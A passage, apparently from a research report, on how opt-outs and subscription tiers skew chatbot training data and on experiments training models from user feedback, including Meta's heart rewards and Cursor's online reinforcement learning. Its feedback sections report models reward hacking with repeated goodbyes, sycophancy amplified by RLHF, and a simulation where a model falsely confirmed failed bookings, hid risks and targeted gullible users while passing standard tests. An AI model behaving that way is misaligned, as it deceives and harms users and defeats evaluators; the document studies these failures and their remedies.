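An opt-out usually covers a whole account, but a user can delete a conversation, or make it temporary, because of its subject. Deletion and temporary chats are therefore more likely than opt-outs to reduce the share of particular topics in the training data. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the ChatGPT histories of 300 people and found that health was the most common topic, at 10.1%. If a tenth of all conversations concerned health, and users deleted or hid 30% of those but only 10% of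 the rest, health would make up about 8% of what remained. That loss is small for such a common topic, but it could be serious for a rare and embarrassing illness that few people ask about.

Removing personal details usually changes a conversation without discarding it. A request to fix the tone of a letter loses little when placeholders replace the names, but a family history or résumé can lose the facts that made the answer right. Removal probably affects many conversations, since most participants in the study by Karnam and colleagues had disclosed personal data by mid-2025, and the kinds of data became more varied over time.

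How rated conversations differ from unrated ones is mostly a guess. People with strong reactions seem more likely to press a rating button, but they could be delighted or annoyed, and others may rate out of habit. OpenAI released 16 data files with the first version of Signals, its published statistics on ChatGPT use. The files break messages down by topic, age, country and plan, but not by whether anyone rated them.

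The date of sampling can also affect which conversations reach the training set. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026, which Anthropic (2026) attributes partly to winter breaks. Anthropic (2026) found in a later report that tax questions were eight times as common on the day before the American filing deadline in April 2026 as on an average day in May. A dataset collected over a single week could therefore contain far too much of one subject, even if nobody had opted out. Sampling across the whole year would solve this, provided the company stores conversations for long enough.

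### What the business tiers contain

The March 2026 report in Anthropic's Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, compares a million conversations from Claude.ai, the consumer product, with a million from the company's own API. Anthropic excludes the API conversations from training by default. The table also includes figures from an earlier edition, in which Anthropic first analyzed the API.

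| | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most common tasks, as a share of traffic (February 2026) | 19% | 33% |
| Change in the share of computer and mathematical tasks (August 2025 to February 2026) | Down 18% | Up 14% |
| Automated use (September 2025 report) | About 50% | 77% |
| Relatively more common (September 2025 report) | Education and writing | Coding and office administration |

In automated use, someone hands Claude a task and adds little or nothing further. In what Anthropic calls augmentation, the user learns something, works on a draft with Claude or asks for comments. The gap between the API and Claude.ai has probably narrowed since September 2025. Anthropic reported in March that automation had decreased sharply on the API, while PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* put augmentation on Claude.ai at 53%, up from 52% three months earlier.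 Anthropic still describes API work as far more likely to consist of direct instructions. Two business uses had at least doubled their share of API traffic in three months: finding and contacting sales prospects, and monitoring financial markets.

Claude.ai was moving the other way, with personal use rising from 35% to 42% of conversations. The additional questions were about topics such as sports, product comparisons and home maintenance. A model trained only on recent consumer conversations would therefore be trained on less programming and more everyday advice than one that used those from a few months earlier, even under the same terms.

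These figures compare products, but whether a conversation can be used for training depends on the account, so they don't show that programming is disappearing from Anthropic's training data. Claude Code makes up a large part of the API traffic, and Anthropic may still train on Claude Code sessions from personal plans by default. How much coding data Anthropic loses depends on how many sessions run under commercial terms, which the figures don't include.

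Claude Code also shows why counting conversations can mislead. It breaks a programming job into many small API calls, which Anthropic's analysis labels as separate tasks, so one afternoon's work may count many times. In the June report, Anthropic found that a typical chat that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds (a figure that includes Cowork, its agent for office tasks), while a typical Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. The 13 rounds are much more useful for a method that learns from the user's next message. A provider that excludes highly automated work therefore loses many realistic tasks but relatively few human reactions.

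Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *How Organizations Use AI* that ChatGPT's text output for Enterprise customers grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, with about half of that growth coming from existing customers. Such growth makes the training set less representative of a provider's traffic, even though the set's contents stay the same. If the invented provider's business conversations doubled to 1,400, they would rise from 35% to 52% of its traffic, but the training set would still be 83% free and 17% paid.

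The most common tasks in ChatGPT Enterprise were writing, communication and pulling information together. Legal work, finance and data analysis were among the less common ones. Larger companies, and those that spend more on research, were more likely to be customers. Within a company, people early in their careers sent many more messages than senior colleagues. The conversations missing from the training set are therefore probably weighted toward the work of junior staff at large companies.

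Microsoft's business product shows a similar pattern. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 82% to 89% of chats with M365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, were for work, compared with 27% in OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT. Just over 2% of Copilot prompts were small talk or entertainment. Copilot users more often wanted help with decisions, analysis and technical problems, or asked about their own company, while ChatGPT users did more creative thinking. The Copilot study excluded schools, universities and data that Microsoft must keep within the EU, so its picture of business use is incomplete.

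Writing dominates the use of both products, however, so consumer conversations still contain a great deal of the most common kind of office work. ChatGPT users send more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, a summary from the United Nations University. If 27% of them were for work, that would be about 675 million a day. OpenAI has plenty of requests to rewrite an email, but it probably has far fewer eligible examples of someone searching a company's internal files for last year's contract with a supplier, because that request makes sense only inside a system connected to the files.

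Employers' policies reinforce the filtering by subscription tier. Washington State University's Copilot policy requires staff to use a university-managed license or turn training off, which keeps all university code out of GitHub's training data if staff comply. If many institutions have similar rules, the code GitHub can train on will come mostly from hobbyists, students, freelancers and employees who ignore the rules.

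### Who is missing from the usage studies

The best-known study of consumer use is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a working paper by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard. It covers 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. UNU reports that the study leaves out business and education accounts, people under 18 and anyone who wasn't signed in.

OpenAI has continued the work in Signals, which samples 100,000 messages a month. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* states that the sample, which then ran from July 2024 to December 2025, also leaves out deleted conversations, users who opted out of training, and accounts that OpenAI had banned or deactivated. These exclusions nearly match the rules for training eligibility. Signals therefore gives a fairly good picture of the adult conversations OpenAI may train on, but it can't show how users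 who opted out differ from the rest, because it excludes them. OpenAI could make that comparison if it were willing to run the same automatic classifiers on those users' messages.

The newest edition, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026 and covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI warns that the dataset probably underrepresents business and technical use because it omits Enterprise accounts and Codex. Omitting Codex matters more than it once did, because by June Codex produced 64% of the text that it and ChatGPT generated for Enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*.

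Outside researchers avoid OpenAI's sampling rules by asking people to export and donate their histories. For a separate study with the same main title as OpenAI's paper, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal use accounted for 55% to 64% in every country, but the subjects differed:

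- health and wellness in India and Brazil;
- translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan;
- current affairs in Nigeria;
- religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan;
- self-reflection in Brazil.

If a provider had few eligible conversations from Pakistan, it would lose much of the Urdu translation in its training data, and more Brazilian conversations wouldn't replace it. Whether this happens is unknown, since the companies don't publish opt-out rates by country. Filtering by subscription tier may even increase poorer countries' share of the training data. In an earlier draft, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found almost no ChatGPT Plus subscribers in their Nigerian and Pakistani samples. If free users opt out less often than paying users, they are overrepresented in training.

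Donated chat histories are also subject to selection effects. The participants in all four countries did paid online tasks, two-thirds were men, and they were less likely than adults in general to have salaried office jobs. Deleted conversations are presumably missing too, because OpenAI erases them. People who dislike sharing their chats are the least likely to donate them and the most likely to opt out of training.

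*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found little sign of this last problem. The study asked 767 people who had donated their ChatGPT data to donate their history on the research platform Prolific too. The 425 who agreed had a median of 0.252 ChatGPT conversations a day, and the other 342 had 0.259, so willingness to share evidently doesn't always go with heavier use. But the most private people had dropped out before this comparison began, since everyone in it had already made the first donation. The study also didn't compare what people discussed, which is where privacy concerns would be most likely to show.

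The way people contribute conversations can make a much larger difference. Karnam and colleagues compared their donated histories with an enlarged version of *WildChat*, whose users had come to a special web page and agreed to publication. They selected 300 heavy *WildChat* users who met the same minimum as the donors, 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. These users averaged 2.6 exchanges per conversation, compared with 6.0 in the donated histories. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella calculated in their draft that *WildChat* also overstates programming by a factor of four to seven relative to their own sample, although that sample contains less technical help than ChatGPT's global average, which would inflate the ratio. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025), a study of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, gives a likely reason for the extra programming: the *WildChat* page was on Hugging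 Face, a site popular with developers.

This skew also affects measurements of private conversations. OpenAI's researchers don't read the messages in Signals, so they tested their classifiers by comparing automatic labels with human ones on *WildChat*. Counts and colleagues used *WildChat* to develop their categories for business conversations, and added others chosen by Microsoft's product managers. A classifier could do well on short, technical *WildChat* exchanges but make more mistakes on a long conversation about a dispute at work. The broad contrast between consumer and business use is too large for such errors to explain, but small differences between topics are less certain.

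### Why reweighting cannot replace a missing group

A provider that knows its training set is unbalanced can give some conversations more weight. A group's weight is its share of the population the provider wants to represent, divided by its share of the training set. In the invented example, paid individuals had 23% of the consumer conversations but supplied only 17% of the training set. Each of their conversations would count about 1.38 times and each free conversation about 0.92 times, which restores the original proportions. OpenAI makes a small correction of this kind in Signals. Because its logging system changed over time, OpenAI weights each day's messages to match the true number sent that day. It says no weight is higher than 1.5.

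For business conversations, the calculation is 35% divided by zero. No weight can fix this, because there is nothing to multiply.

A group with very few conversations is almost as difficult. Suppose a training set has 990 conversations from one group and 10 from another, and the provider wants each group to count for half. Each of the 10 must then count about a hundred times as much as each of the others. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the 1,000 conversations then carry about as much statistical information as 40 equally weighted ones. Training would repeat the same 10 conversations many times, and the model might learn their accidental details, such as one person's habit of asking for bullet points.

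Weighting also works only if the people who remain in a group resemble the people who left it. If the paying users who opted out were mostly lawyers and therapists, counting the remaining paying users more heavily would restore the number of paid conversations but not the legal and therapeutic ones. To correct for that loss, the provider would have to know users' occupations and still have conversations from some lawyers and therapists.

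A provider could try using consumers' work conversations as a substitute for business conversations. This is reasonable for tasks that look the same in both tiers, such as shortening a memo. OpenAI knows roughly which tasks it would need, because Chatterji and colleagues classified 8.7 million Enterprise messages automatically, without anyone reading them. But OpenAI's business agreement promises not to use customers' content to improve its services without their consent, and a customer might argue that this also covers statistics derived from its messages. Even if the provider knew the exact mix of business tasks, it could only give more weight to business-like conversations that individual users had.

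### Substitutes for business conversations

Providers can obtain work conversations in other ways, though each brings its own selection effect.

Providers can get conversations most easily from their own staff. GitHub has trained on data from Microsoft employees, and Anthropic's European summary mentions employees who use internal versions of its models. These employees do real work with deadlines, and the company can ask them what went wrong. But software companies have many programmers and few nurses or insurance adjusters, so staff conversations mostly add more data about programming, which is already a common subject.

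Paid annotators can fill particular gaps in the training data. For example, a provider can hire accountants to write accounting questions and judge the answers. It then knows who wrote each example, which it often doesn't with user data. But an accountant who invents a problem usually knows its solution, while real users leave out important facts, change their minds and attach the wrong file.

Developers also create simulated tasks by building an artificial company with invented emails, spreadsheets and customer records, then having the model work in it. If a program can check the result, such as whether an invoice adds up, the developer can generate many examples without human judges. This works much better for the automated tasks that are common on the API and don't depend on a user's reaction than for questions of tone or tact. The simulation is also only as realistic as its designers'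 knowledge of the work allows. Counts and colleagues found that people in consulting used Copilot for only about half of the activities their jobs involve, so even perfect logs of AI use would give an incomplete picture of the job.

Customers who opt in supply real API traffic, but OpenAI's conditions for trading free tokens for it make the shared part less typical. OpenAI excludes Enterprise customers and asks those who share to leave out sensitive, confidential or proprietary information, which is much of what distinguishes business conversations from consumer ones. Requests in which the model uses tools don't qualify for the free tokens, so developers have the least incentive to share traffic from agents that search files or run programs. Free tokens also probably appeal more to a small start-up than to a bank. A provider could still learn a lot from these customers about how software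 calls its models, but they are unlikely to be representative of all businesses.

### When a skew changes behavior

An unbalanced training set doesn't necessarily produce an unbalanced model. The proportions of free users, paid users and businesses hardly matter if all three would prefer the same answer to a prompt and the training set has enough examples of that kind of prompt. For example, the correct way to calculate overtime under a given contract is the same for a free user and a business. A skew also does little harm if the model learned the missing material elsewhere, such as from public code, or if the conversations are a tiny part of its training.

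The proportion of each group in the training set matters when groups want different things and the model can't tell them apart. Suppose long answers work better in 58% of the invented provider's free conversations, 35% of its paid ones and 30% of its business ones. Long answers would then suit 45% of all conversations but 54% of those in the training set. Training the model toward the majority preference in that set would make its answers longer, even though short ones would suit most of the provider's traffic. If prompts revealed which group a user belonged to, the model could learn what free and paid users each prefer, but it would still have no examples of what businesses prefer.

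The effect of this skew also depends on how the provider uses the conversations. If it takes only the prompts and has experts or a program grade new answers, the skew affects only which tasks the model is trained on, and users' tastes don't affect the reward signal. If users' own ratings are the reward signal, that signal reflects the tastes of the people who rate, which may differ from those of people who don't.

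Having no conversations of a certain kind in the training set can also be worse than having only a few. A model that has seen only a few long legal negotiations may handle them by drawing on other legal text, but one that has never practiced with a company's internal search tool may fail at a basic step, such as checking whether a document is out of date. The provider can't tell from the composition of the training set alone whether this happens. It would have to test the finished model separately on each group's tasks, including those of businesses whose conversations were never used for training.

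## Experiments that train models on user feedback

To find out how users' reactions affect a model, a developer has to train at least two models that differ only in how much weight those reactions were given in training. Meta has done this with live users of its chatbot. Academic teams have run smaller experiments on published conversations or with simulated users.

### Hearts for Meta AI

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold a response to give it a heart, and they do so for about one response in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a million responses from these conversations to train a small model to predict which ones got a heart. They oversampled hearts so that 10% of the examples had one, and counted every other response as a negative. The researchers used de-identified conversations under the chatbot's terms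 of service, so the paper gives outsiders a rare chance to trace the path from a clause in those terms to a change in a model's behavior.

The team used the predicted chance of a heart as a reward signal, alongside helpfulness and safety scores from models trained on data from paid annotators. It trained three versions of a large model from Meta's Llama family, weighting helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in each and varying only the weight on hearts. Meta then randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

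| | Hearts ignored | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from live users, compared with the first version | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million responses instead of 1,000. Meta's 95% confidence interval for this gain is about 19% to 37%, so the effect is almost certainly real. The interval for the smaller gain is about 0.7% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person can send many.

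The model became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but its answers stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The heart predictor was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so the team expected it to improve only tone and style.

Training on hearts also taught the model to say goodbye. People often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest heart weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions ended about half as many responses with a follow-up question. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

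Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these are hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. Under the formula behind such scores, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time. The loss on any one answer is modest, but it affects every kind of request, including those from people who never give hearts.

The heart predictor can also influence a chatbot that isn't trained on hearts. Across ten earlier models, its average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. The team suggests using it alongside other checks to block releases that would get fewer hearts.

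### Learning from the next message

Written complaints are far more common than heart reactions. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) classified the user messages in *WildChat*, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% asked for another attempt and gave feedback, while only 1.25% expressed praise. The team had a small Llama model use the complaints to rewrite the unsatisfactory answers, then trained it to prefer the rewrites to the originals.

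An AI judge, asked to choose as the user would, compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The model won 32.5% of the comparisons before training and 52.0% afterward. But a model trained on rewrites made without the first answer or the complaint won 46.3%, so about 14 points of the 19.5-point gain came from the rewriting and training procedure, and about 6 came from the user's reaction.

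The same team also tried a reward model that used each user's past preferences. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares two models' answers, this raised the win rate from 20.9% to 77.9%. A generic reward model that used no information about the users reached 77.0%. Ten human judges preferred the trained models to the original in 73% to 74% of comparisons, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback.

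Jin and colleagues also found that the model learned more from the feedback of 1,268 people than from the same amount of feedback from 10 heavy users. A provider that learns mostly from its most active customers may therefore gain less than it would from the same number of conversations spread across more people.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* trains a model toward the answer it would have given after reading the user's next message. This method produced smaller gains. With 14,000 conversations chosen because they contained feedback, a model with 8 billion parameters improved by 0.8 to 2.6 points on five tests. With randomly chosen conversations, it gained at most 1.4 points and lost 0.6 on hard math and coding problems. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the math and coding problems.

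As a check, the researchers also trained the smaller model to imitate the chatbot's answers in the same conversations. Its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Many of the answers came from older, weaker models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. The answers in old chats can evidently be poor examples to imitate, even when users' reactions to them are useful.

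*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan et al., 2026) splits each follow-up message into parts before training on it. Corrections, which point out something any good answer would need, change the model's default behavior. Optional wishes, such as a request for an analogy, train a second component, which can adjust the finished answer or leave it unchanged. The method ignores the rest, such as unrelated requests. In real conversations, about 19% of the parts were corrections, 43% were optional wishes and 38% were neither.

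This method raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on a test of following exact instructions by 3.8 points, to 69.7%. When the team left out the examples that taught the second component to leave good answers unchanged, the score fell to 57.6%, about 8 points below the untrained model. Teaching a model what some users want can therefore make its answers worse if it doesn't also learn when users don't want it.

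Much of this research uses simulated users, and its results may not hold for real users, whose feedback can be harder to use. When Li and colleagues compared the two, an AI annotator judged that feedback was fully usable in 97.0% of the training tasks with simulated users, compared with 50.4% of those with real users. Jin and colleagues raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but with simulated users who pointed only to steps that human annotators had already marked as wrong.

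### When the prompt was the problem

Suppose Dana, the invented tenant, asks for "a letter to my landlord" and gets a polite one. She replies that it should be shorter and threaten legal action. The first letter was a reasonable response to her request, and even a better model could not have inferred from her prompt that she wanted a threat. If a developer treats her reply as evidence that the first letter was bad, the model may learn to put legal threats in other people's letters.

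In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether such complaints improve training. They took 20,000 *WildChat* conversations in which users complained and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers using either the original request alone or the request and the complaint. They then trained two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen conversations, without using any complaints.

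| Source of the new answers | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random conversations, request alone | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Conversations with complaints, request alone | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Conversations with complaints, request and complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

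Using the complaints gave the best scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by researchers. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users, it gave the worst scores of the three training methods, and Vicuna scored lower than it had before the training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model trained to guess unspoken wishes follows those requests less closely.

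They also examined what led to the feedback. In LMSYS, a collection of conversations from a website where people test chatbots against each other, prompts that led to complaints were slightly worse than average. In *WildChat* they were not worse, so bad prompts explain only some complaints. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses, so they explain few complaints.

Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. In LMSYS, many came from people who were trying to get the chatbot to break its safety rules and praised it when it did. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would therefore reward some of these failures.

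Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the tests are at fault. They inserted one error into each of 2,000 good answers and asked two models to improve them, with and without simulated feedback. The larger model fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it, while the smaller one fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it. In the cases where the larger model had needed the feedback to fix the error, a strong AI judge preferred the corrected answer only 54.6% of the time, although it could also declare a tie.

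With feedback from real conversations, the judge did even worse, preferring the revision that had fixed the problem in 34% of such cases. This figure is much less certain, because a human annotator and the automatic check often disagreed about whether a revision had fixed the problem. Their kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors. The team did not train a model on the revisions, so it has shown that feedback contains useful information but not that a model trained on it would retain that information. Still, an AI judge also scored Liu and colleagues' models, and it may have missed some of their improvements.

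Users leave many of their reactions out of their next message. For *ThoughtTrace*, by Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), 1,058 people chatted with one of 20 models and privately noted what they thought of its answers. Leading language models had difficulty inferring these thoughts from the conversation. Only 2.9% of the users' messages asked for another attempt at the same task, a much smaller share than in *WildChat*. This difference may be partly because the participants were paid and the categories differ, but better models may also be giving users less to correct.

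A provider could instead infer users' reactions from their behavior. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse and eye movements of 59 online workers as they read chatbot answers. With this data, a reward model predicted the workers' preferences with 64% accuracy, up from 55%. The sample was small and the eye tracking required a webcam, but a website can record mouse movements without asking users to rate anything.

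### How approval turns into behavior

User feedback changes a model in four steps:

1. A user reacts while reading the answer, usually before she can know whether it was right. Dana gives her letter a thumbs-up before the landlord has replied.
2. Only some users react, and they may differ from the rest.
3. The reward model picks up anything that tends to accompany approval, such as accuracy, warmth, agreement or a goodbye.
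4. Reinforcement learning spreads those traits to the answers everyone gets.

A small bias can grow in the last step. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that differ only in whether they agree with a mistaken user, and they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. The usual formula for learning from comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, turns this preference into a reward gap of about 0.41, the natural logarithm of 60/40. Developers normally add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behavior. If training then runs to its optimum, the result is:

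> new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(reward gap ÷ strength of the penalty)

If the original model agreed with mistaken users 30% of the time, training with a penalty strength of 0.4 would raise that rate to 54%, and a weaker penalty of 0.1 would raise it to 96%. Real training usually stops earlier, and the reward for accuracy may counteract this increase. Still, training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

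*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a general proof of this effect for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Sycophancy is telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. It increases at the start of training if answers that endorse the user's view have a higher average reward than the model's other answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that shared working conditions can bias paid raters in the same direction. Checking whether the raters agree would not reveal this bias. OpenAI also blamed a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025 on giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

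Feedback may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found sycophancy in models with no feedback training and another that could not reproduce that finding in OpenAI's models. The formula fits either result because it describes how training increases a tendency the original model has to some degree.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Duke University researchers Naveed and Fain (2026) measured how far approval and accuracy can diverge. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy first, one to be mildly agreeable, one to be strongly agreeable, and one given no special instructions. All four scored between 53% and 54% on ordinary knowledge questions. When a user kept insisting on a wrong answer, accuracy was 81.9% for the accuracy-first version, 59.6% for the one without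 special instructions, 44.7% for the mildly agreeable one and 8.7% for the strongly agreeable one.

Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one of these versions. On a five-point scale, those who used the accuracy-first version rated it 3.66 for respect on average, compared with 4.47 for the strongly agreeable version. They were also less satisfied than users of any other version. In a separate study, 198 people each got feedback from one of the versions on emails they had written, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ detectably between versions.

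Naveed and Fain did not train a model on the ratings, and they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. People may also have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone more than its disagreement. But the ratings did not distinguish the strongly agreeable version from the one without instructions, even though the strongly agreeable version was far less accurate under pressure. A developer who relied only on these ratings would reject the most accurate version and have no reason to avoid the least accurate one.

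### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when a model is trained only to win users' approval. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users, using KTO, a method that needs only such labels. The users talked about personal problems or politics, asked whether to try something harmful, or wanted to book a ticket. The booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see the error.

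Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The model told users that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. In the personal-problem conversations, the team also tested a version where only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and the others appropriate advice. It did this without being programmed to look for vulnerable people, because giving each group the answers it approved of produced the highest average reward.

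The model could recognize the 2% from their descriptions, which implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the descriptions left this out. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original, because the tests didn't include the descriptions that triggered the behavior.

The experiment shows that such targeting can happen, but not how often it would with real users. Williams and colleagues chose situations in which bad answers would earn approval, and they call the setup for harmful choices unrealistic. Unlike Meta, they had no separate reward for helpfulness or safety. They point out that Wen and others, working at the same time, found a milder version of the problem, in which feedback training could lead a model to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

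Meta's later experiment partly confirms the concern. With real users, the model again learned superficial ways to win approval, and the gains were largest in emotional conversations. But Han and colleagues report safety only as an average over test prompts, which could easily miss a change that affected one user in fifty. Li and colleagues found that half of real feedback is not fully usable, which suggests that simulations may also exaggerate how quickly a model learns good or bad behavior from users.

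### Tested remedies

Meta's simplest remedy was to give hearts less weight. A weight of 0.1 kept about a third of the increase in hearts, reduced helpfulness much less, and led to no repeated goodbyes, though "Bye" still appeared almost three times as often as in the original model. The team proposes counting hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, but did not test this.

When Jin and colleagues used a reward model to filter out poor examples, training on complaints improved the win rate in their user-based test by 23.4 points, compared with 2.5 points without the filter. Some of that improvement may reflect the preferences of the reward model used to select the examples. Meta tried removing unsafe examples from its heart data, but this helped only marginally, so it relied on the separate safety reward.

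In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, an AI judge removed conversations it flagged as harmful before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model also developed a subtler problem, as it stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of their trips. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the personal-problem conversations, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests, which made the problem harder to detect.

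*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes limiting sycophancy directly by choosing the model closest to the normally trained one that is no more sycophantic than the original. This requires the developer to recognize sycophantic answers reliably, which is much easier when the answer concerns a wrong date than when it gives advice about a marriage.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of interpreting missing feedback. A user who doesn't copy an answer may still have liked it, and some kinds of answers attract more reactions than others. The method estimates both effects, and the paper reports more accurate reward models and better results after reinforcement learning. Meta's heart data has the same problem, because every answer without a heart counts as a negative.

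Training on later outcomes would address the first of the four steps, in which users react too early. If the reward depended on asking a traveler the next day whether her ticket was valid, the model would not be rewarded for a false confirmation. Meta looked at a cruder outcome, whether new users were still active in their second week. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The team warns that such long-term signals can be much harder to predict from individual responses. A user may also return because she has become dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to show what effect a longer time horizon would have.

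Training on delayed outcomes would also reduce users' privacy, because the provider would have to keep the conversation, or a record linked to it, until the outcome was known. Thirty days would be long enough for a plane ticket, but often not for a dispute over a deposit.

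## Products whose models learned from live use: Cursor and ChatGPT

Cursor and OpenAI have both described training models on the reactions of the people using them. Cursor presents its method as a success and has updated its models every few hours. In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it and had to explain the failure.

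### Cursor Tab and the cost of a bad suggestion

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain that Cursor published on September 12, 2025, describes how the company trains Tab on the implicit signals from this use.

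Cursor wanted Tab to interrupt people less. Sometimes nobody could predict the next edit from what is on the screen, and it is best to show nothing. GitHub Copilot handled this with a filter, which Parth Thakkar examined in 2022. A small separate model computed a score from 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead changed Tab itself so that it would not produce the bad suggestions.

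In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, Tab should show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

> 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. A model that maximizes this reward will therefore show the first and withhold the second. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and Tab's ability to jump to other places in the code.

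Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, a type of reinforcement learning. The math behind this method holds only for on-policy data, meaning data from suggestions made by the version being trained. Suppose one update teaches Tab to stop suggesting a kind of comment that users always reject. The old logs would still be full of those comments and would contain no reactions to what Tab now suggests instead. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can collect the data for the next step. At the time of the post, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

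The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Together, these changes imply about 1% more accepted suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had previously accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions, they would now see 790, accept about 253, and reject about 537, down from 750. Programmers got about as much help with fewer interruptions, as the reward was designed to achieve.

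Copilot's 2025 releases showed much the same pattern. GitHub warned that acceptance rates can favor short, simple suggestions, and this applies to Tab too. Cursor takes length into account, which may reduce the problem, but its post gives no figure for how much accepted code people later kept.

### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer is Cursor's model for longer jobs. It reads files, edits code and runs commands under a user's direction. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar loop for it:

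1. Cursor serves a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, to users.
2. The editor records how they respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions.
3. Cursor turns the responses into reward signals and adjusts all the model's weights.
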